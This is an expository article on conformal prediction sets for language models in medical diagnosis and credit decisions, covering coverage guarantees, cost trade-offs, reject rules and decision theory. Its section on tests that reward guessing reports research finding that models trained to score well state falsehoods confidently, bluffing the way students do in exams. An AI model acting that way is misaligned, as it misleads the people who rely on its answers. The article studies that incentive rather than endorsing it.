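# Prediction sets instead of single answers from language models in high-stakes decisions

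## What a prediction set is and what it promises

A prediction set is a short list of candidate answers that a model returns instead of a single answer. The user chooses in advance how often the list may omit the right answer, for example in one case out of ten, and the method keeps omissions at or below that rate. Statisticians developed the method for models that label images or forecast numbers. Researchers have since applied it to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, aiming to use it in fields like medicine and finance, where a wrong answer can do serious harm.

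Suppose a patient comes into an emergency department suddenly short of breath. A physician gives the notes to a language model and asks which of four diagnoses fits: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs), heart failure or asthma. The model can answer "pneumonia" or "pneumonia, 30%". It can also answer "pneumonia, pulmonary embolism or heart failure", a list from a procedure that misses the right diagnosis for at most one patient in ten on average.

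A single diagnosis, which statisticians call a point prediction, doesn't show how close the second most likely diagnosis was. Bellotti and Zhao (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI*, use a similar example and object that a doctor given only a diagnosis cannot know how far to trust it. Adding a probability helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often such predictions are correct. In their example, if a weather service puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on each of 50 days, it should rain on about 38 of them. If it rains on only 20, nobody should rely on the service's probabilities. The probabilities that neural networks report can be poorly calibrated too. They are internal activations rescaled to between 0 and 1, and Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, note that this rescaling does not calibrate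 them.

A prediction set's guaranteed miss rate holds even if those figures are wrong. But the set doesn't show which candidate is most likely, so the physician has to find another way to choose among the three.

### Coverage and the error rate

Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains an acceptable answer, that is, an answer that passes whatever rule the task lays down. For the breathless patient exactly one diagnosis is right, so the rule is simple. The error rate, written α (alpha), is the share of cases in which the user will tolerate a miss, and the target coverage is 1 − α. If X stands for a new case, Y for its right answer and C(X) for the set, the requirement is

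P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Coverage alone is easy to get. A program that listed all four diagnoses every time would always include the correct one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes another method that, at α = 10%, lists every option with probability 90% and otherwise lists nothing. It meets the target exactly but gives the reader no information about the case. A useful method has to reach the target with short lists, so its performance is usually measured by set size, the number of candidates in the list.

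Conformal prediction is the standard way to do this. It uses past cases with known answers to set a threshold, and the list includes every candidate that passes. The idea goes back to Samuel Wilks's work of 1941 and 1942 on tolerance regions, which are ranges meant to hold a given share of a population. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators turned it into a method for machine learning in papers of 1998 and 1999. In 2002 they and Harris Papadopoulos published the "split" version, which needs less computation and is the one most people now use. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) reports that Glenn Shafer coined the name in December 2003, while he and Vovk were writing the field's first book.

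### Building the set

Split conformal prediction needs a trained model and a calibration set, which consists of past cases with known right answers that the developer held back from training. It also needs a fixed list of options with a probability for each, which a free-text answer doesn't come with. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on each of the n calibration cases and note the probability it gave to the right answer. The score for that case is one minus this probability. A score near 0 means the model put nearly everything on the right answer, and a score near 1 means it all but ruled the right answer out.
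2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 cases and α = 10%, this is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, score every option as though it were the right answer, and keep each option whose score is at or below the threshold.

Say the 90th smallest score comes out at 0.80. Then for 90 of the 99 calibration patients the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of at least 0.20, and from now on the procedure keeps every diagnosis that reaches 0.20. Three invented patients, one of them the patient from the emergency department, get lists of different lengths:

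| Patient | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and a wet cough | pneumonia 0.62, heart failure 0.25, pulmonary embolism 0.09, asthma 0.04 | pneumonia, heart failure |
| Wheezing, with a history of asthma | asthma 0.93, pneumonia 0.04, heart failure 0.02, pulmonary embolism 0.01 | asthma |
| Suddenly short of breath | pneumonia 0.30, pulmonary embolism 0.28, heart failure 0.24, asthma 0.18 | pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart failure |

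The lists get longer as the model's probabilities spread out, as a reader would want. For the breathless patient, a single answer would have left out pulmonary embolism because of a gap of two percentage points. But the threshold can also exclude a diagnosis over a gap that small. Asthma misses the list by two points, and a physician who sees only the set cannot know this.

A better model has a lower threshold. If the 90th smallest score had been 0.40, a diagnosis would need a probability of at least 0.60 to stay in the set. The set for the patient with the cough would then contain only pneumonia, and the breathless patient's set would be empty. For a related score, Angelopoulos and Bates avoid empty sets by always keeping at least the top candidate, which can raise coverage but never lower it.

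When the answer is a number, the set is an interval. Suppose a model forecasts quarterly revenue and the score is the size of its error. If the 90th smallest error across 99 comparable companies is $8 million, a forecast of $120 million becomes an interval from $112 million to $128 million. Every company gets an interval of the same width, however volatile its revenue. A common remedy is to divide each error by an estimate of how volatile that company's revenue is, so that more volatile companies get wider intervals.

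The coverage guarantee holds for any score the developer chooses, but the size of the sets depends on the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in using the method, because a poor score produces sets too large to be useful.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee rests on one assumption about the data, that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. This means that changing their order does not change their joint distribution, so the cases were equally likely to turn up in any order. Independent draws from one population are exchangeable. So are charts that a clerk pulls at random from a single drawer without putting any back, even though each pull affects the next.

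The 99 calibration patients and the new patient each have a score, although the new patient's can't be computed until the right diagnosis is known. Under exchangeability, the 100 patients are like charts in a shuffled pile, so if there are no ties, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores are below it, so it is at or below the 90th smallest calibration score, which is the threshold. The right diagnosis is on the list when its score is at or below the threshold, so the list contains it with probability 90%.

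This also explains the n + 1 in the formula. With 100 calibration cases and α = 10%, the new case brings the total to 101, so the formula selects the 91st smallest score, for coverage of 90.1%. The 90th would give only 89.1%. In general, when scores don't tie, average coverage is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n + 1). If the calibration set is too small, the required rank is larger than the number of scores, and the procedure returns every option. At α = 10%, for example, eight cases would require the ninth smallest of eight scores. At α = 1%, the same thing happens with fewer than 99 cases.

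Coverage would hold even if the model were badly overconfident or wrong most of the time, but the sets would be larger. Angelopoulos and Bates note that if the scores were random noise, each set would be a random sample of the options, large enough to reach the target coverage.

The held-back cases matter because a model usually fits its training cases more closely than new ones. Scores on the training cases therefore run low, and a threshold based on them would exclude too many right answers on new cases. The original version of the method, full conformal prediction, avoids this problem without holding any cases back. It adds the new case to the training data with a trial answer, refits the model, and repeats this for every possible answer. This makes better use of scarce data, but refitting a large language model for each candidate answer is not feasible in practice.

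### What the guarantee leaves open

The 90% is an average over both the possible calibration sets and the new cases that follow. Statisticians call this marginal coverage. Each of these averages makes the guarantee weaker than it sounds.

If a hospital calibrates once and keeps the threshold, its long-run coverage may be above or below 1 − α, depending on which cases it happened to calibrate on. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a formula for this spread. If cases come independently from one population, scores don't tie, and (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, the threshold's long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution (a bell-like curve confined between 0 and 1) with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For 99 calibration cases at α = 10%, the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so a hospital could easily have 87% coverage, by chance, for as long as it keeps that threshold.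 With 1,000 cases, the standard deviation falls to about one point. Angelopoulos and Bates say coverage is typically between 88% and 92% with 1,000 cases, and suggest that this number is enough for most purposes. A hospital that wants more protection can calibrate at a slightly smaller α, chosen to make the chance of falling below its real target as low as it wants.

Average coverage over new cases can also hide failures for particular groups. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B, with sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B. These sets still achieve the promised 90% marginal coverage. Conditional coverage is a stronger property that would rule this out. It requires the sets to meet the target for each kind of case separately and, in its strictest form, for every individual input.

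The 90% guarantee applies across the stream of patients and does not directly give the probability that a particular patient's list contains the true diagnosis. If the model's probabilities in the table were exactly right, the breathless patient's three diagnoses would include the true one with probability 0.30 + 0.28 + 0.24, or 82%, and the wheezing patient's single diagnosis would be correct with probability 93%, even though the same valid procedure produced both lists at the same α.

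A 95% guarantee describes how often the procedure's sets contain the right answer over many cases, and it gives no probability for any single case. People get this wrong often enough that Hullman and colleagues single it out. They cite applied papers that describe split conformal prediction as "personalized" or "individualized", and they compare the mistake to thinking that a particular 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Even specialists make this mistake. Bellotti and Zhao explain a set {B, D} at the 95% level by writing that their patient, John Smith, has one of those two diseases with 95% probability.

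Guaranteeing coverage for every individual input makes prediction sets too large to be useful when inputs are so detailed that no exact one has any real chance of recurring, as with a full set of continuous measurements on a patient. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) gives a short proof of this result, which researchers have known since at least 2012. If a method guarantees coverage of 1 − α for every such input, whatever the distribution of the data, its sets must contain on average at least a share 1 − α of all the options. For four diagnoses at 90% coverage, this means an average of 3.6, no better than a program that lists all four nine times in ten and none otherwise. If the answer is a number with no upper or lower limit, the average width of the interval is infinite.

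Suppose a world is identical to the real one except that, for one exact patient record, all four diagnoses are equally likely. That record has no chance of appearing among the calibration cases, so no method can use the data to tell the two worlds apart. A method whose guarantee must hold in both worlds therefore has to list nearly every diagnosis.

A developer can either accept a weaker guarantee than one that holds for every individual, or make stronger assumptions about the data. For a weaker guarantee, the developer can sort patients into a few groups beforehand and set a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration cases. The 90% guarantee then holds within every group, but each group needs enough calibration cases.

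## Comparing the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of a longer list

A list of three diagnoses is more likely than a single diagnosis to include the right one, but an emergency physician may need a scan or a blood test to rule out each extra candidate. Whether the list is worth that work depends mostly on the consequences of a wrong answer, and simple arithmetic is enough for a first comparison.

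Call the loss from missing the right answer the miss cost, M, and the time, money or testing that one further candidate takes the review cost, R. Let p₁ be the share of cases in which the model's first answer is right, and pₖ the share in which the right answer is somewhere among k candidates. Assume for now that a reader who sees the right answer on the list always picks it. The average costs per case are then

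- for a single answer, (1 − p₁) × M
- for a list of k candidates, (1 − pₖ) × M + (k − 1) × R

Only k − 1 reviews count, because the reader has to consider the first candidate either way. The list is cheaper when (pₖ − p₁) × M is larger than (k − 1) × R, or

M / R > (k − 1) / (pₖ − p₁).

The right-hand side is the average number of extra reviews needed to avoid one miss. If a miss is worse than that many extra reviews, the list is the better choice.

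In a hypothetical case, a model's first answer is right 80% of the time, a list of three answers includes the right one 95% of the time, and reviewing each extra answer costs 2 units. If a miss, meaning a case where the right answer isn't given, costs 100 units, the expected cost is 0.20 × 100 = 20 for the single answer and 0.05 × 100 + 2 × 2 = 9 for the list. If a miss costs 10 units, the expected costs are 2 and 4.5, so the single answer costs less. The list requires two extra reviews per case and raises coverage by 15 percentage points, which works out to 13.3 extra reviews for each miss avoided. At 2 units per review, the two options break even when a miss costs about 27 units.

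A better model can make the list harder to justify. If the first answer were right 96% of the time and a list of three included the right answer 99% of the time, avoiding one miss would take 67 extra reviews, and the break-even miss cost would rise to 133.

p₁ and pₖ should be estimated from past cases with known answers, not from the model's stated confidence. If a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time, a user who believes it would put the cost of the single answer at 5, below the list's 9, when the true cost is 20.

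Conformal prediction produces lists of different lengths, but the costs add up, so the average set size can stand in for k. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (Bi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for this calculation, though from statistical classifiers and not a language model. The classifiers sorted 3,434 people in a Canadian research network into Parkinson's disease, an "atypical" group of related and other neurological conditions, and healthy controls. The single label was right for 89.3% of records. Prediction sets contained the right category for 93.4% and averaged 1.85 categories, or about 21 extra reviews per miss avoided. Merging the sets from 21 analyses, which made different assumptions about missing data, raised coverage to about 99% with an average of 2.29 categories, or roughly 13 extra reviews per miss avoided. The longer lists therefore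 needed fewer extra reviews for each miss avoided, but an average of 2.29 categories out of only three leaves most of the diagnosis still to be made.

### Readers who choose badly and readers who catch mistakes

Readers don't always pick the right candidate from a list. If they pick it in a share s of the cases where it is listed, the list of three leads to the right answer in 0.95 × s of all cases. With a miss cost of 100, the list's cost is (1 − 0.95s) × 100 + 4, which equals the single answer's 20 when s is about 88%. If s is lower than that, the single answer is better.

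Raising the miss cost barely lowers this threshold, because it also raises the cost of a wrong pick. Even if the review cost were zero, the reader would have to pick correctly more than 84% of the time (0.80 / 0.95) when the list contains the right answer, and always taking the model's first choice already achieves 84%. So a reader who can't improve on the model's ranking gains nothing from the list, however high the miss cost is.

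The calculation also assumes that the reader accepts the single answer every time. A physician who is told "pneumonia" may notice that it doesn't fit and find the right diagnosis herself. If she does this for a share c of the wrong single answers, their cost falls from 20 to 20 × (1 − c), which is below the list's cost of 9 once c passes 55%. But presumably she would also correct some of the cases that the list misses. If she corrected the same share of them, the list would cost 5 × (1 − c) + 4, and c would have to exceed 73% before the single answer cost less. Neither estimate includes her extra work or the right answers that she wrongly overrules.

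*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 US radiologists assessed 20 cases with advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model long since surpassed by newer ones. The model's single answer was right in 15 cases, and its list of five contained the right diagnosis in 16. The lists therefore added 80 diagnoses to review and avoided one miss, though a gain of one case in 20 is too small to measure well. The radiologists repeated a wrong single answer only 25% to 31% of the time, but they went along with a wrong first item on a list 63% to 80% of the time. These lists had a fixed length and no coverage guarantee, so the result doesn't carry over directly to prediction sets, but it does show that a list can make readers less likely to catch a mistake, which the simple formula leaves out.

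### When some mistakes cost more than others

Comparing only whole lists can also miss a list of intermediate length with a lower expected cost. In the invented case, suppose the second candidate is right 10% of the time and the third 5%. Adding the second saves 0.10 × M and costs 2, so it is worthwhile once M, the miss cost, exceeds 20. Adding the third is worthwhile only when M exceeds 40.

| Miss cost | One candidate | Two candidates | Three candidates |
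|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 12 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 102 | 54 |

At a miss cost of 30, three candidates beat one, but two beat both.

The general rule is to add a candidate when its probability exceeds R / M. *The optimum class-selective rejection rule* (Ha, 1997) expresses the average loss as a weighted sum of the error rate and the average number of candidates kept. *Set-valued classification* (2021), a survey of methods that return several labels, gives the simplest form of the solution. If each candidate adds λ to the loss and a miss adds 1, the set with the lowest average loss contains every candidate with a probability of at least λ. Ha's formula differs from the arithmetic here only in that it also counts the first candidate, so a set can be empty.

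The conformal procedure with a score of one minus the probability also keeps every answer above a probability threshold. Choosing an error rate therefore amounts to choosing how many times worse a miss is than an extra answer on the list, even if nobody calculates the ratio. In the emergency department example, the threshold was 0.20. If the model's probabilities were accurate, this would be the best threshold for a hospital that considered a miss five times as bad as one more review, a ratio that seems too low for a pulmonary embolism.

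It is also strange to put one price on every miss. Let M_y be the cost of missing diagnosis y and p_y its probability. Leaving y off the list costs p_y × M_y on average, so y belongs on the list when

p_y × M_y > R.

The patient with a fever and a wet cough had a 9% probability of pulmonary embolism and a 4% probability of asthma. Suppose that missing an embolism costs 500, missing asthma costs 20 and reviewing a listed diagnosis costs 2. Leaving a diagnosis off the list then costs 45 on average for the embolism and 0.8 for asthma, so only the embolism is worth the review. An embolism would belong on the list at any probability above 0.4%, but it would never be this patient's top answer, and the list built at α = 10% left it out. Hullman and colleagues make the same point with a skin condition that is more likely to be psoriasis than melanoma. A doctor may still do better to follow it up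 as melanoma, because a delay would do so much harm if it were.

Weighing costs this way can make the list too long to be useful. If missing a disease has a cost of 10,000 and reviewing it has a cost of 2, the disease belongs on the list at a probability of only 0.02%, and a patient with a cough could get a list of nearly every deadly disease that causes one. The rule also depends on accurate probabilities, and few hospitals have enough past cases to check a model's estimate of one in five thousand. The review cost has to include everything that follows from listing a diagnosis, such as radiation from a scan or a biopsy prompted by a false alarm.

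Ordinary coverage counts a missed cold and a missed blood clot alike, and because it is an average, it can hide regular misses of a rare and dangerous disease. Bi and colleagues guarded against this by setting a separate threshold for each diagnosis, with a target of 95% for the atypical group and 90% for the others. The single label was right for only 10.3% of the atypical patients, while the sets contained the right category for 98.1% of them. This group made up 5% of the participants but accounted for the entire gain in coverage, since for everyone else the sets contained the right category slightly less often than the single label named it. The case for these sets therefore depends heavily on how harmful it is to miss an atypical patient. A user who counted all errors equally would see a gain of only four percentage points.

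### What misses cost in medicine and in finance

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues estimated in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023) that 371,000 Americans die and 424,000 become permanently disabled each year because doctors miss a dangerous disease or diagnose it late. They multiplied the number of new cases of 15 diseases by published rates of missed diagnosis and of resulting harm, then scaled the result up to cover all diseases. The disease counts come from hospital discharges in 2012–2014 and cancer registries in 2014. The combined total of 795,000 deaths and disabilities has a plausible range of 598,000 to 1,023,000, and counting cases more strictly lowered it to 549,000.

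Doctors miss or delay the diagnosis in an estimated 1.5% of heart attacks, 9.5% of pneumonias and 35.6% of aortic aneurysms and dissections (bulges and tears in the body's main artery). The estimated rate for venous thromboembolism, the group of vein clots that includes pulmonary embolism, is 20.4%, or about 65,000 missed or delayed diagnoses a year. About 35,000 of those cases end in death or permanent disability.

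These figures give a rough idea of what the cough patient's 9% means. If more than half of missed clots lead to death or permanent disability, investigating about 21 such patients would prevent one of those outcomes. This assumes that the physician would otherwise have missed every clot and that a timely diagnosis would have prevented all the harm. Newman-Toker and colleagues call the preventable share uncertain, and they left out harm from unnecessary tests and from treating conditions that would never have troubled the patient. Those harms belong to the review cost, so the study helps to estimate M but not R. It also can't be used to forecast how much harm prediction sets would prevent, because the mistakes were made in ordinary care without them.

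Most diagnostic errors do less harm than missed blood clots. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, a review of past hospital records, found errors in 52 of 347 patients. Of those 52, 43 were harmed, but only five suffered major harm. A hospital that applied the harm rate for missed blood clots to every wrong answer would overstate the average harm of a miss and make its lists too long.

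In finance, both costs are easier to put in the same unit. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in customer annoyance, and refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. On a payment of $1,000, these figures make refusal the better choice once the chance of fraud passes 3.8%, so the bank can be right to refuse a payment that is almost certainly legitimate. On a payment of $100, the threshold is about 15%.

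A single answer chosen to minimize expected cost is a fairer comparison for the prediction set than the most probable answer, because it also accounts for some errors costing more than others. The set still has an advantage if somebody can check the case. Suppose a bank loses $1,000 if it approves a fraudulent payment and $40 if it refuses a legitimate one. At a 3.8% chance of fraud, approving and refusing each lose about $38 on average. If the bank keeps both possibilities open and settles the matter with a $5 phone call to the customer, it comes out about $33 ahead. Calling is the best choice whenever the chance of fraud is between 0.5% and 87.5%. If the customer doesn't answer, the bank must still choose between approving and refusing.

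Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested a similar policy on 15 public datasets, again without language models. One dataset covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, of whom 22.1% defaulted. The policy sent a case to a human reviewer when its set contained both "default" and "no default", or neither. With a single threshold set for 90% coverage across all clients, the sets included the right label for only 57.7% of defaulters. Separate thresholds for defaulters and non-defaulters raised this to 90.3%. When a missed defaulter counted as 10 units of loss, a false alarm as 1 and a review as 0.5, the policy cut expected losses by 13.6% compared with a single answer already tuned to those weights.

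The coverage result is more convincing than the saving. The 10-to-1 ratio is assumed rather than calculated from a bank's recorded losses, and the paper's cost totals are inconsistent. One table, averaged over all 15 datasets, gives a cost per case of 0.340 for the tuned single answer and 0.021 for a policy that refers 71.9% of cases to a reviewer. The 0.021 must exclude the reviews, because at half a unit each they would add 0.36 to the average cost per case. Including them brings referral to about 0.38, which is more than the tuned single answer. Elsewhere the paper reports 0.510 for the tuned single answer and 0.313 for referral at the same review price, a saving of 39%.

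Percentage savings have another weakness, which follows from Elkan's objection to a German credit dataset, also among the 15. Its published costs are 5 for lending to somebody who defaults, 1 for refusing somebody who would have repaid, and 0 for a correct decision. Elkan points out that a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal should have the same cost. Correcting this wouldn't change which loans to approve, because the difference in cost between lending and refusing stays the same for each kind of applicant. But it would change the total cost, and therefore any percentage saving.

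### Where the idea comes from

Chow's reject rule, from work published in 1957 and 1970, compares the cost of a wrong answer with the cost of declining to answer. His paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) deals with pattern recognition systems that have this option. Suppose a wrong answer has a cost of 1 and a refusal has a cost of c. If the most probable answer has probability p, giving it has an average cost of 1 − p, so the system should refuse when p is at most 1 − c. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in this form for any number of possible answers.

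With c = 0.2, the system answers only when p is above 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this case to show that the system needs to determine only whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. It gives the same answer whether p is 0.88 or 0.96. Poor calibration therefore matters less than it might seem, at least for cases far from the threshold.

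Refusing to answer can sometimes be better than giving the list of three. In the invented case with a miss cost of 100, suppose that passing the case to a specialist costs 10 and always produces the right answer. That is less than the cost of the single answer, which is 20, but slightly more than the cost of the list, which is 9. If the specialist cost 8, the best choice would be to refer the case without showing a list.

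Chow's rule allows one answer or none, and Ha's rule extended it to allow lists of any length. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) describes a refusal as a list of every possible answer, which makes Chow's rule a special case. Cost-sensitive classification, the subject of Elkan's paper, deals with the other half of the problem, which is that some mistakes are worse than others. It chooses the single answer with the lowest expected cost.

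All of these methods need somebody to set the penalties. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers* objects that a penalty for refusal has no direct practical meaning and that practitioners may find it hard to choose, and *Set-valued classification* raises the same objection to λ. Both describe methods that instead fix the error rate and then look for the smallest sets that meet it. A hospital can probably agree on one miss in 20 more easily than on how many blood tests a missed diagnosis is worth. But choosing an error rate implicitly sets that number too, and the hospital may never notice what it is.

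### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that tests that favour guessing are a main reason why models state falsehoods with confidence. Some errors arise earlier, when a model first learns from text. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, for example, they expect it to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but developers tune their models to do well on these tests, so the models guess, which Kalai and colleagues compare to students bluffing in exams. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with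 instructions to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. It also proved, with a proof it describes as trivial, that declining to answer is never the best strategy under right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer. These results show that the incentive to guess exists and is common, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Measuring that would take an experiment that trained the same model with and without credit for "I don't know".

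Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. This is Chow's rule written as an exam instruction. Compared with a right answer, declining loses one point and a mistake loses ten. Ideally, they would match the deduction to the harm a mistake does in practice, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the application and its users.

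*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument from tests to reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Reward models learn from human ratings, and raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. A list of three diagnoses is a hedged answer, so a language model trained on those scores may have learned to avoid giving one even when it would serve the user better.

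A grader who accepts lists of answers has to penalize length as well as misses. If any list containing the right answer got full marks, the best strategy would be to list every possible answer. In the invented case, the grader would deduct 100 points for a miss and 2 for every candidate after the first.

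## Choosing an action from a set when errors are costly

A physician given a list of three possible diagnoses still has to decide whether to start antibiotics, order a scan or send the patient home. She must act before she knows which diagnosis is right, and an action that suits one may be dangerous if the patient has another.

A decision-maker's best choice depends on her goal. To get the best results on average, she has to weigh each possible result by its probability, which a prediction set doesn't provide. If she mainly wants to avoid bad results in all but a small share of cases, a set can be enough. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, derives both claims from one simple model of a decision.

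### The action with the best worst result

Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, proved the claim about sets. Their medical example has four conditions that a chest X-ray might show and four actions. Each combination has a utility, a score that is higher the better the result. The researchers drew up these scores with AI assistance:

| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | More tests |
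|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Pneumonia | 0 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| COVID-19 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 8 |
| Lung opacity (a hazy area) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

They assume that the physician wants to maximize her value at risk, a measure from finance. The value at risk of an action is the highest utility that it reaches with probability at least 1 − α. Suppose an action has a 70% chance of a utility of 10, a 26% chance of 7 and a 4% chance of 0. At α = 5% its value at risk is 7, because its utility is at least 7 with probability 96%. At α = 3% its value at risk is 0.

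If the physician has only a prediction set, she can find each action's worst result among the conditions in the set and choose the action whose worst result is best. For a set of COVID-19 and lung opacity, the worst results are 0 for no action, 3 for antibiotics, 4 for quarantine and 8 for more tests, so she orders tests. The result will be at least 8 if the true condition is in the set, and sets miss the true condition in at most a share α of cases. Kiyani and colleagues prove that for α below 50% this "max-min" rule gives the best guarantee for someone who knows only the sets and their coverage.

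They also prove that a well-chosen set loses nothing that matters for this goal, even though it contains much less information than a full set of probabilities. Simeone gives a short proof for a single patient. It starts with the action that has the highest value at risk, v, and forms the set of all conditions under which that action scores at least v. By the definition of value at risk, this set contains the true condition with probability at least 1 − α, and the action's worst result on the set is at least v. No other set with that coverage can guarantee more, because an action with a higher worst result would also have a value at risk above v. The max-min rule applied to this set therefore does as well as a physician who knows all the probabilities.

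But the list has to suit the decision. Suppose the probabilities for one patient are 44% for COVID-19, 40% for lung opacity, 9% for normal and 7% for pneumonia, and α is 10%. The three most probable conditions have a combined probability of 93%, and the highest floor is 4, from ordering tests. Replacing "normal" with "pneumonia" lowers the combined probability only to 91% and raises the highest floor to 7. The theorem shows that a set can be all the physician needs to receive, but the developer still needs the utilities and good probabilities to build the best one.

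### Risk-Averse Calibration

Since nobody knows the true probabilities, Kiyani and colleagues designed a procedure called Risk-Averse Calibration that starts from a model's estimates and corrects the sets with past cases:

1. For each case, treat the model's probabilities as correct and work out the highest floor that any action could guarantee at each level of coverage. Higher coverage usually means a lower floor.
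2. Choose a coverage level for the case by maximizing the floor plus β times the coverage. The number β acts as a reward for coverage and is the same for every case.
3. List every condition under which the chosen action reaches its floor.
4. Set β to the smallest value at which the lists contain the right answer often enough in the calibration set. The new case counts as one more case, so the procedure repeats this step for each answer the new case might have.
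5. Apply the max-min rule to the finished list.

Poor probabilities lower the floors, but the usual coverage guarantee still holds.

By design, the procedure gives some patients more coverage than others. Suppose raising coverage from 90% to 100% would lower one patient's floor from 10 to 4 and another's from 8 to 7. If β is 30, the extra coverage is worth 3 points, so the second patient gets it and the first doesn't. Average coverage for the two is 95%, but the first patient has a one-in-ten chance of a miss.

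The medical experiment used a public collection of chest X-rays and an image classifier, not a language model. The researchers trained the classifier on 70% of the images, calibrated on 10% and tested on 20%. They compared Risk-Averse Calibration with a rule that uses past cases to adjust the model's probabilities, then takes the action with the highest expected utility. That rule had the highest average utility, but it chose no action for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. Risk-Averse Calibration at α = 2% did so for fewer than 10%, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. It also guaranteed higher utility floors than three other ways of building prediction sets at every error rate tested.

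Average utility fell more in a second experiment, on film recommendations. At α = 5%, the procedure recommended 75% fewer films that the user had rated 1 or 2 out of 5, but average utility fell by 15%.

### When the average hides a dangerous action

The guarantee limits how often results fall below the promised floor across all patients, but not among those given a particular action. If a hospital treats 1,000 patients at α = 5%, the guarantee allows about 50 results below the floor. If the hospital sends 50 of those patients home, all of them could have results below the floor while the guarantee still holds.

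*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) requires the guarantee to hold separately among the cases that receive each action. This is harder than setting a threshold for each age group, because changing the sets also changes which patients receive which action. In a test on the same X-ray collection at α = 5%, the new method was the only one to meet the target for every action. The original procedure never chose quarantine, while the new one chose it for 2.72% of images. The average set grew slightly, from 3.252 to 3.373 conditions.

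Those are long lists when there are only four conditions. Under the utilities in the table above, the max-min rule orders more tests whenever two or more conditions remain. The sets can average 3.252 conditions only if at least three-quarters of them contain two or more. If Zhu and colleagues used the same utilities, the original procedure avoided dangerous mistakes largely by testing most patients. That may be sensible in a hospital with spare testing capacity, but it makes the utilities very important, especially the 4 points for testing a healthy patient.

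Unlike a scan, which doesn't change whether a patient has pneumonia, a treatment affects whether she recovers. For decisions where the action affects the outcome, *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (Zheng and Jin, 2026) gives each possible action its own set of outcomes. The coverage target must apply to the outcome of the action the rule chooses, because meeting it for each action separately isn't enough. Suppose the set for treatment A omits a bad outcome in 5% of patients, and the set for treatment B does so in a different 5%. The max-min rule favours whichever treatment looks safer, so it may pick the faulty set each time and miss the outcome in 10% of patients. Zheng and Jin give a calibration method that meets the target for the chosen action, and they found that ignoring the action's effect harmed both coverage and utility.

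### Counting what the set leaves out

Value at risk doesn't depend on how bad the worst results are, as long as they are rare enough. In the example with a 4% chance of scoring 0, the value at risk at α = 5% would be the same if that outcome were a patient's death.

Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, instead assume that the physician wants to minimize her expected loss, where a higher number is worse. She knows only that the right answer lies in the set with probability at least 1 − α. For each action, they show that the highest expected loss consistent with this knowledge is

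worst loss in the set + α × (worst loss outside the set − worst loss in the set),

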